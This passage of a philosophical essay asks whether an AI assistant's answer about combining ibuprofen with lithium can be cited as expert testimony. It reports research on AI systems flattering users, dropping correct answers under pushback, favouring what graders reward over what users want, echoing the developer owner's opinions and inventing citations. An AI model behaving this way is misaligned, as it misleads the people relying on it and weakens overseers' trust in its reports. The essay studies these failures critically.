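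Magnus gives a fuller argument for the second premise in *On trusting chatbots*. He holds that a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no model of the world they are talking about. On his view, telling it to be careful and answer truthfully only adds words to the text it continues. Magnus considers an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and found it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that Li's model was trained only on Othello moves. A chatbot is also trained on chatter about the game and Shakespeare's play of the same name, so any representation it has of the board is only part of its model of discourse, and other parts may interfere.

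That concedes more than Magnus needs to, because a model of discourse that contains a good enough model of the kidneys can be right about lithium for the right sort of reason. We would need tests to find out how many errors the interference causes. In *Output first*, Wyatt would instead redefine bullshit by the quality of a model's output, so language models would produce it only some of the time. But calling output bullshit would then mean calling it inaccurate, and Frankfurt's point was that bullshit can be true.

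Even if models are indifferent to truth, the first premise may be false. Hauswald's account of authority requires only reliability, so he is committed to rejecting the premise. His 2026 reply, *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*, appeared on SERRC, a site where philosophers answer each other's papers. He thinks a source could be indifferent to truth without being unreliable.

A well-known example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey supports the same point. A schoolteacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because that is her job, and her pupils learn biology from her. She isn't a bullshitter, since she takes care to report the science correctly, but her case shows that a source's words can be reliable for reasons unrelated to what the source believes.

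I think Hauswald is right about this, but his reply leaves the friend with more to find out. Indifference in a person is a warning sign because what they say then depends on what they do care about, such as a sale or applause. What a language model writes likewise depends on what its training rewarded. If graders rewarded correct answers about drugs, an indifferent model may be very reliable about drugs, but if they rewarded answers that people liked, it may be reliable only where people like the truth. So she can ask what the assistant's answers track instead of whether it is honest.

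### Somebody to answer for the claim

Mizrahi's second argument is about responsibility:

1. If language models cannot take responsibility and be held accountable for their outputs, they should not have the status of epistemic authorities worthy of our respect.
2. They cannot take responsibility or be held accountable.
3. So they should not have that status.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a stronger conclusion by a similar route. They take from Robert Brandom the idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to defending the claim and acting on it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire has not really asserted it, because she doesn't understand that she ought to run. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can make such a commitment. Since machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that they cannot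 testify or even state claims, and that their outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for them.

They deny that machines can be responsible on the grounds that responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and that we couldn't tell real remorse from a show of it in something without an expressive face and body. They don't insist on this reason, because the argument works with any other reason for the same conclusion.

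The weak point is the step from "not an assertion" to "no reason for belief". Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. He denies that the parrot is describing anything, but he allows that a listener may infer that something red is there, because the squawk reliably accompanies the colour. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and add that the listener is responsible for the inference. The squawk therefore has some value as evidence, even though there is nobody to blame if it is wrong. The same is true of the assistant's answer about ibuprofen, if testers have found that its answers tend to match the facts.

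Sparrow and Flenady also write that ChatGPT cannot stop when a light turns red or be held responsible if it fails to. Connecting a model to a car's brakes would fix the first problem, but a better model would not remove the second, which is the real objection. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz similarly argue in *Chatbot Apologies* (2025) that although a chatbot readily produces the words of an apology, it isn't the kind of agent that can apologise. When a pharmacist apologises for a mistake, she admits a fault that could have consequences for her, and she will probably be more careful with the next customer. An assistant loses nothing by apologising, and its apology does not by itself change the model that the next user consults.

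Some philosophers think that responsibility can be shared instead. In an article listed by SERRC (2025), Orestis Palermos uses John Greco's idea of "massively shared agency" to challenge the assumption that AI cannot testify because it lacks intentions. He also asks how responsibility for AI outputs should be distributed. Someone would still have to identify the people who share that responsibility.

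According to Sparrow and Flenady, a person who vouches for a machine usually needs some way to check that it is working properly, but not a complete explanation of how it works. Having observed it over time may be enough if her peers regard her judgment as sound. Her standing to vouch for it typically comes from belonging to a profession or from her own record. The man with the headache has neither, so he can't vouch for the assistant himself. If his friend challenges him and he replies that the machine said so, he has offered an excuse rather than a justification, a distinction Sparrow and Flenady borrow from the philosopher John McDowell.

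A pharmacist who had tested the assistant on drug questions could vouch for it, and she would have a reputation to lose. But the man's argument would then depend heavily on her. He would also have to ask exactly what she had vouched for. It could be unfair to hold her responsible for an answer she had never seen, and she might reasonably vouch only for the assistant's general accuracy on the kinds of question she had tested.

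### Credibility without goodwill

Many philosophers hold that trust involves more than reliance because it assumes goodwill. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, describes something close to goodwill in cooperative speakers, who care about getting things right for the people they are talking to, and this care is a kind of respect. An assistant that cares about nothing has no goodwill towards the man, so on this view he can't properly trust it.

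In *Credible LLMs*, a talk on research in progress, Löschke (2025) proposes judging language models by their credibility rather than their trustworthiness. A trustworthy adviser aims at the good of the person she advises, and a credible one aims at the truth. A friend who cares about us may tell us what to do, all things considered. A virologist in a pandemic can tell a government roughly how many people will die without a lockdown, but whether to have one also depends on the harm to schoolchildren and much else outside her field. Löschke wants language models to behave like the virologist and supply reasons for the user to weigh. He thinks reliability alone is too low a standard, because we also rely on things that give us no reasons, as someone stuck on a mountain relies on an old rope when there is no other way down.

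Löschke accepts that a model cannot be oriented towards the truth in the way a person can. He therefore looks for behaviour that would serve the same purpose, and suggests three requirements:

- It should present information neutrally, without nudging the user towards a decision.
- It should be able to tell users things they don't want to hear.
- It should mark where its expertise ends and say where reliable information is missing.

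These suit the trustworthiness question because testers can check them without settling whether a model has a mind. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for virtuous behaviour, along with competence and answers that others can show to be false if they are. The demand for neutrality needs qualifying, though. A pharmacist who learned that a customer was about to take ibuprofen with lithium would try to stop him, and an assistant that told him not to combine them would be better than one that set out the considerations in an even tone. Löschke's real worry is pressure that goes beyond the evidence, and the evidence about this combination is alarming.

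His second requirement is the easiest to test, and current training methods put it under the most strain.

### Answers that please the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It arises partly because the people whose ratings guide training often prefer answers that agree with them. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was an extreme case, but milder forms are common.

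Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, put mathematical and medical questions to three leading models of the time, then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers in 58 per cent of cases, usually for the better. In 43.5 per cent they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in 14.7 per cent from a right answer to a wrong one. Objections that came with citations were the most likely to make a model give up a right answer, so a user who has read something false and quotes it may get it confirmed.

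Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, told five models that a brand-name drug had a newly discovered side effect and asked for a note advising people to take the generic version instead. The advice made no sense, because the two were the same drug under different names, and the models could recognise this. Some models still wrote the note every time. The models complied far less often when the researchers told them that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drug. A test of expertise would not have detected this problem, because the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it.

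A friendly manner may also reduce accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer, more sympathetic replies. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, they report that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user sounded sad. A patient who is frightened about her tablets is therefore at more risk of being misled than a tester who asks about the same tablets in neutral language.

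All these studies used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages may not apply to the man's assistant. But the studies show what the friend should look for, and a made-up example shows how much it could matter. Suppose that when people ask neutrally, an assistant calls 95 per cent of safe drug pairs safe, and 5 per cent of dangerous ones. When people show that they hope for a yes, the figures rise to 99 and 40 per cent. Someone who initially thinks a pair is equally likely to be safe or dangerous should be 95 per cent confident that it is safe after a yes to a neutral question, but only 71 per cent confident after a yes to a hopeful one.

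In the same example, an unwelcome answer is stronger evidence than an answer to a neutral question. If the man hopes for a yes and the assistant says no, the odds that the pair is dangerous go up by a factor of 60, compared with 19 for a no to a neutral question. People already reason this way about flatterers. If a friend who praises everything tells a writer that her novel is dull, she should probably believe him. So sycophancy mostly weakens appeals to an assistant that agreed with the person citing it, and the man's appeal is of this kind.

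### Answers that please the grader

A model that had stopped flattering users might still aim at something other than the truth. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which graders score a model's answers. They compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more.

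This experiment is the closest the evidence comes to a test of honesty, because it separates what a source aims at from how often it is right. If a grader marks answers about lithium against an official list, a model that aims to please the grader will give the friend correct answers about lithium. But graders mark some questions by impression, such as whether a long explanation is sound. On those questions, a model may learn to produce whatever looks sound to the grader, which could also look sound to the friend. Because the versions had no safety training, the experiment doesn't show how strong this tendency is in the products people use.

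An AI assistant's conscientiousness depends partly on its settings. A careful pharmacist looks things up even when she is tired, while an assistant checks as much as its settings allow. Kelly and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 show how much difference these settings can make. A company that lowers them to save money makes its assistant less conscientious in every way that matters to a listener, even though its answers may sound the same.

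### Answers that suit the developer

Unlike Walton's hired expert witness, a model is not paid, but the company that trains it and writes its hidden instructions has its own interests, and some of its customers may pay for influence. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies and tested it with 179 people. Participants often did not notice the advertising, and they preferred the replies in which it was hidden. If a painkiller's maker could buy such a mention, the man would probably not know.

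Influence can also be unplanned. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects such as the war in Gaza. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match it. xAI changed Grok's instructions. Users could discover this behavior only because the app displayed the searches.

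Neither case shows that developers shade answers about drug interactions, and it is hard to see what most of them would gain by doing so. A source may be biased on some questions and not others, as a hired witness may be reliable about everything except the case. The friend has more reason to worry if the man asks which assistant is best or whether its maker has broken the law. She can check for this bias by asking the assistant the same question with only the company's name changed and seeing whether the answer changes, which she couldn't do with a human witness.

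### Whether the company can stake its reputation instead

A company has a reputation, money and lawyers, even if its model doesn't, so the man could say that the assistant is trustworthy because its maker would suffer if it weren't. Courts have begun to decide when a company is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells people.

An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated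 the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

The ruling closes the testimony gap for one kind of statement, a company chatbot's explanation of the company's own rules. By putting the chatbot on its website for that purpose, the company has in effect vouched for it, and a customer can cite the answer as the company's word. But the maker of a general assistant doesn't have the special knowledge of lithium that an airline has of its own refund policy. The tribunal also heard nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. The stake was small too, since Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

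The makers of general assistants have been more successful at avoiding responsibility. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist, which falsely stated that he was accused of embezzlement. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled against him. Among other reasons, it found that he had suffered no damage and that the journalist had quickly discovered the claim was false. It also held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong.

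Defamation has its own rules, and a patient poisoned by an assistant's advice would bring a different claim. Still, the reasoning is a problem for anyone who cites the company's stake as a reason to trust the assistant. A warning that the assistant makes mistakes is honest and useful, but it means the company doesn't vouch for any particular answer, so the man can hardly tell his friend that OpenAI stands behind a statement it has told him to check.

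Regulators can also raise the stake. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as part of an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reports that the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October, and that the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Although an inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, it gives companies a reason to care about how their products behave in general. But one wrong answer about ibuprofen would not prompt a federal inquiry.

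The pharmacist's calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a company gains one unit from each pleased user and loses 10,000 when an error becomes a public scandal, but only one error in a million becomes one. The expected loss from an error is a hundredth of a unit, far less than the gain from a pleased user. On these invented figures, the company has almost no financial reason to prevent any single error, even though its reputation is worth far more than a pharmacist's.

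An AI system may even benefit from telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A pharmacist can also lose a customer by giving him bad news, but her colleagues and licensing board don't judge her by how much he enjoyed the conversation.

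A company's stake in its reputation protects users much better against repeated errors than against isolated ones. If an assistant gave the same dangerous answer to everyone who asked about lithium, some of them would fall ill, a doctor or journalist would probably notice, and the company would have a strong reason to correct it, as OpenAI had with its flattering update. So the man can fairly cite the company's reputation as a reason to think the assistant isn't grossly unreliable on common questions. This reason is much weaker if he asked about a rare drug, or if he pushed the assistant towards an answer that few other users would get.

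The stake would be closer to a pharmacist's if the company sold the assistant to hospitals, guaranteed its accuracy on drug interactions and paid for each error found by the hospitals' staff, who would know enough to detect them. Alternatively, a pharmacy could have a pharmacist read each answer before a customer saw it. She would probably catch the ibuprofen error, and if she didn't, the man would at least have the name of someone who could lose her licence.

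## The consistency question and machines that learned from the experts

Suppose the man also asks assistants from two other companies, and both answer that ibuprofen is safe with lithium. When his friend raises Walton's consistency question, "Is A consistent with what other experts assert?", he can say that every source he asked agrees. She has read the official warning, so she knows that pharmacologists disagree. But with a rarer drug, she might find nothing from pharmacologists either way, and would have to decide how much more support three assistants provide than one.

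In Walton's classification of the critical questions, evidence that other experts deny A stops the argument, but their agreement doesn't strengthen it. Yet people often cite agreement as extra support, and it can be very strong.

### The value of a second opinion

Agreement is evidence because people who work independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, a listener at first considers both answers equally likely, and each source is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. After hearing one source, she should be 90 per cent confident in its answer. If two sources err independently, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time. So when they agree, they are right 81 times out of 82, or about 98.8 per cent of the time.

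Now suppose the sources tend to err on the same questions. Both are right on 86 per cent of questions, both are wrong on 6 per cent, and only one is right on the other 8 per cent. Each is still right 90 per cent of the time, so testing either one alone would show no difference. But when they agree, they are right only 86 times out of 92, or about 93.5 per cent of the time. The agreed answer is more than five times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the sources were independent.

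Goldman works out the general case in his 2001 paper *Experts*. He uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If X and Y both say A, then:

odds of A afterwards = odds before × P(X says A | A true) / P(X says A | A false) × P(Y says A | X says A, A true) / P(Y says A | X says A, A false)

Here P(… | …) means the probability of the first thing given the second. In the example, X's word multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If Y is independent of X, Y's word multiplies them by 9 again. But if Y shares X's errors, Y agrees with X in 86 of the 90 cases where X is right and in 6 of the 10 where X is wrong, so Y's word multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

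A guru's blind followers add no evidence, because they repeat him whether he is right or wrong and the last factor is 1. The factor is also 1 for someone who repeats the guru only 80 per cent of the time, as long as she is no more likely to do so when he is right than when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* (2006) that it is not true in general that dependent opinions add nothing, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who compared several gurus before choosing one would support Coady's view. Her choice is some evidence that the guru knows what he is talking about, even if she now repeats everything he says.

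Bayesian treatments of Walton's scheme make each critical question a variable that affects how much the expert's statement should change the listener's belief. This suits the consistency question especially well, since Walton asks whether the other experts agree but not why. In his terms, a challenger who shows that they all copied one source has undercut the support their agreement gave.

### A model that repeats its teachers

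When an AI assistant agrees with pharmacologists, it may just be repeating them, because it learned about drugs from text they wrote. Its agreement counts as a second opinion only if it is less likely to agree with them when they are wrong than when they are right.

Training might achieve a little of this. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an experiment with tiny models and training text in which half the answers were false. When all the false answers followed one consistent rule, the models preferred a true answer to a false one 47 per cent of the time, which is about chance. When the false answers were divided between two rules, the figure was 79 per cent, but probably only because dividing them made each false answer rarer than the true one. Measured against all the false answers together, the true answer got about 48 per cent of the probability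 in both cases.

So a model may filter out mistakes that individual experts make, because other writers make different ones or none. It is much less likely to filter out a mistake shared by a whole field. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and a model that had learned only from their writing would probably have agreed. Its agreement would have been no evidence against the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers.

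Repetition can still be useful. If the assistant faithfully repeats what pharmacologists say about lithium, its answer is as good as theirs, though the man can't count it as one more pharmacologist. If a single pharmacist gives him unusual advice and an assistant agrees with her, her view is probably common in the literature, which is a reason to think she isn't eccentric. And if the developers gave textbooks more weight than internet forums in training, the model's answers partly reflect their judgment of whom to follow, much as the woman's choice of guru reflected hers.

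Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add support for a first expert's claim. The second expert can reach the claim independently of the first, for example by running an experiment, or can examine the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. An AI system could do either. A model that recalculates a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function does more than repeat the dose in a textbook, even if it learned the formula from that textbook.

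### Deference to named authorities

An assistant may also repeat an expert's opinion that the user has just typed in. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 openly available models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. They asked each question once without a hint and eight times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". The person in the hint had one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from first-year student to board-certified physician. At each rank, one hint was right and one was wrong.

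The models generally moved further towards an answer when a higher-ranking person endorsed it. A small DeepSeek model got 54 per cent of one set of medical questions right without a hint. It got 92 per cent right when a physician endorsed the correct answer and 19 per cent when a physician endorsed a wrong one. A wrong hint from a first-year student lowered its score by only 2 points. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more confident than it was without a hint.

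These figures show that such agreement adds little evidence. The model agreed with physicians 92 per cent of the time when they were right and as much as 81 per cent of the time when they were wrong. In Goldman's formula, its agreement may therefore multiply the odds that a physician is right by as little as 1.14. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, the model's agreement might raise a listener's confidence in her answer only to 91 per cent.

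The effect may be weaker in the assistants people use. Mammen and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and they took each answer from the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model reason in writing first. Several models scored near chance without a hint, so they had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the physician's hint. Deference also can't explain some of the results. On the same medical questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher after a wrong hint from a first-year student than after no hint.

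Still, the man can easily check whether an assistant independently agrees with his psychiatrist by asking it in a new conversation and not mentioning what she said.

### Mistakes that models share

Competing companies train their AI assistants on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the assistants are less independent as experts than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company, and also when the models were more accurate,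 even if they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since examiners write wrong options to look plausible and people fall for the same ones. But in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. They compared each of 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Better models are right more often, so the answers they agree on may still be correct more often, but a second model adds less to the first than its own accuracy would suggest.

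On a yes-or-no question, two sources that are both wrong always give the same answer, so a listener needs to know how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this from the two error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between the errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

For two sources that are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, this comes to 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent. The table shows the results for the earlier example.

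| Correlation between the errors | Both wrong | Confidence after the two agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 96.2% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 94.9% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 93.5% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% | 90% |

Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between the written verdicts of pairs of open models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 0.39 among nine models from seven companies, and 0.60 for the closest pair, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The example with a 93.5 per cent result is therefore worse than average but realistic. The comparison is only a rough guide, because these models had different error rates from the ones in the table.

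Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By a standard formula from survey research, nine voters with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.98 per cent of the time. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people are equivalent to between 4 and 5.8 independent voters on such tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of a hundred people had chosen, and many sentences were ambiguous.

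Forecasts show a similar gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. The pairwise correlations had predicted a little over 2 per cent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent, but even 3 per cent is above the prediction.

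A majority vote among many assistants could give the man a less reliable answer than the best single assistant would. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer to some of these was wrong. A proponent who knows which model has the best record in the field should therefore usually cite that model rather than the majority.

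Some evidence is more favourable to second opinions from machines. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same wrong answer every time. A larger model from Meta consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also finds that agreement among separately trained models can help pick out correct answers, provided their errors differ.

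The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues used open questions, which have many possible wrong answers. Suppose two independent sources are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. They will give the same wrong answer about once in a thousand questions, so when they agree, they are right about 99.9 per cent of the time. The man would learn more by asking two assistants what happens when somebody takes ibuprofen with lithium than by asking whether the combination is safe. If both said that the kidneys clear less lithium, they would be unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, though they could have learned it from the same page.

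Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that requires no knowledge of pharmacology. They give each model a statement and, separately, its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two assistants each accepted both "ibuprofen is safe with lithium" and "ibuprofen is dangerous with lithium", the friend would know that they shared an error. But the check can't detect a shared error if both assistants consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

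This affects how someone should weigh sources that disagree. Goldman points out that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. Suppose nine assistants all answer yes, and their unanimous answers are right 91 per cent of the time, as in Kohli's study. A pharmacist who is right 95 per cent of the time answers no, and her errors are independent of theirs. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, she is nearly twice as likely to be right as they are.

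### Agreement across repeated runs

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. As with the man's ten conversations, repeated answers show how consistent the model is, but a consistent answer can be false.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined the answers OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave to graduate-level science questions, each asked fifty times. On about three quarters of the questions, at least 80 per cent of the answers were the same, and 48 per cent of those majority answers were wrong. A smaller model in the same family was no less accurate, but its answers were less consistent. GPT-4.1 is now old and the questions were very hard, so a current assistant would surely do better on questions about common drugs. For every model Ding tested, more consistent answers were also somewhat more likely to be right.

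Such checks may become less useful as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that vary from run to run, but about as many that recur every time. Repeating a run would then catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

### Two results that experts did not expect

A listener can give too much weight to agreement, but two mathematical results in 2026 showed that she can also give too much weight to disagreement.

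In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only barely faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

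The other result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about *n*³ operations for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2, the lowest possible value. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November, that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works. The November proof adds that no method can have a lower exponent.

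A listener who went by what experts expected would have rejected both results. But Walton's question is about what other experts *assert*, and an expectation is weaker than an assertion. Nobody had proved that the exponent was 2 or that Erdős was right. Mathematicians had good reasons for their guesses, such as the failure of many clever attempts to show otherwise, but they still called them conjectures. Their opinions also may not have been independent. When a famous mathematician makes a conjecture, some of his colleagues probably believe it partly because he does, so Goldman's warning about gurus applies to human experts too.

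These cases don't show that AI systems are usually right when they contradict experts. We know about them because the proofs held up, and false proofs rarely make the news. To judge a model's disagreements with experts in general, we would need to know how often the model had turned out to be wrong.

Some invented numbers show how a listener can take both expert expectation and a proof into account. Suppose she has heard what most researchers expect, and puts the chance that the exponent is above 2 at 5 per cent. A model then gives the exponent as 9/4. If the model is ten times as likely to give this answer when the exponent is above 2 as when it is not, her confidence should rise to about 34 per cent, so she should still side with the researchers. If she then learns that the proof has passed a check that catches all but one in 10,000 false proofs, her confidence should rise above 99.9 per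 cent. The experts' expectation gave her good reason to doubt the model's answer, but it gives her very little reason to doubt the proof once it has been checked.

### When dissent should defeat an AI's claim

Walton's rule that a conflict with other experts defeats the argument seems right for an AI system when the system's answer doesn't explain the experts' evidence. Pharmacologists have records of patients whose lithium rose to dangerous levels after they took painkillers like ibuprofen. The assistant's bare "yes" gives no reason to set those records aside, so the warning would defeat the man's argument even if the assistant had an excellent record on other drugs.

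When the experts have only an expectation, and the AI system has produced something they can examine, their dissent should only require the proponent to supply that evidence. Carneades can represent this. Gordon and colleagues let each domain sort the questions, so mathematicians could decide that a conflict with expert opinion requires the proponent to produce the proof but doesn't defeat the claim by itself. Doctors could keep the stricter rule for advice that patients act on at home.

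Many cases fall in between. Suppose an assistant suggests that a patient has a rare disease, and her doctor doubts it. Unlike the assistant, the doctor has examined her, but he may never have seen the disease. If a cheap blood test could confirm or rule it out, his doubt is a reason to order the test before starting treatment rather than to dismiss the suggestion.

How much harm waiting would do also matters. Suppose the assistant had answered the man by citing a new trial in which ibuprofen did not raise lithium levels. The official warning would no longer settle whether it does, because the pharmacologists who wrote the warning might not have seen the trial. But he still shouldn't take the tablet until a pharmacist has read the trial, since waiting would at worst prolong his headache. Mathematicians could likewise wait for somebody to check the unit distance proof. After nine mathematicians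 had verified it, they were better experts than the model for a person who could not follow the proof to cite.

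## The backup evidence question for citations, stated reasoning and proofs

When the friend asks Walton's last question, "Is E's assertion based on evidence?", the man goes back and asks the assistant why ibuprofen is safe with lithium. It gives him three paragraphs about low doses and healthy kidneys, with four links. Her question has two parts, and this reply may answer only one of them, even though it looks like what she asked for.

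### Good reasons and the reasons behind the answer

The first part of the question is whether there is evidence for A, and the second is whether E's assertion rests on it. A juror might hear a strong case against a defendant and then vote guilty because she dislikes his face. There is evidence of his guilt, and she could recite it afterwards, but she would have voted the same way if the case had been weak. Her vote is therefore not evidence of his guilt.

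A human expert's reasons normally answer both parts at once. When a pharmacist explains that ibuprofen makes the kidneys clear less lithium, she states a fact about the drugs that is also her reason for advising against taking them together. People do sometimes invent reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair on the far right, and said they chose it for its quality. But a pharmacist learned how the drugs work before she advised anyone, and her advice follows from what she learned.

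A language model can easily give reasons that played no part in its answer. If someone asks for reasons after the answer, the model generates them as a likely continuation of a text that already contains the answer. If the assistant wrote "yes" because the man's wording showed that he hoped for a yes, it will probably then give reasons for "yes", and those reasons may even be good ones.

How much this matters depends on how well the friend can judge the evidence herself. If she can judge it completely, she doesn't need to know where it came from. Otherwise she is relying on the source to have weighed it, so she needs to know whether it did. The table compares three kinds of backing a model can offer.

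| Backing | What a layperson can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | That the source exists, and often that it supports the claim | That the source is sound and fits her case |
| Stated reasoning | Sums, and any step that uses a fact she can look up | The other steps, and that this reasoning led to the answer |
| Computer-checked proof | That independent programs accept it | That the formal statement means what the theorem means |

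### Whether the cited sources exist

A citation should be the easiest backup evidence to check, because it points to something outside the conversation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action.

Models without web search still invent many sources. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three models for references on the intensive care of brain injuries and strokes and told them not to make any up. Of the 300 references, 28 per cent did not exist. The rate was 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, 27 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 50 per cent for Grok-4.

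Web search seems to make citations more reliable. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) asked about bone and joint surgery with web search available, and classed 7 per cent of 2,736 references as fabricated. The true figure may be lower, because they counted a real study as fabricated if PubMed, a large index of medical papers, did not list it. Only 49 per cent of the references were correct in every detail, but many of the errors were minor ones in page or index numbers.

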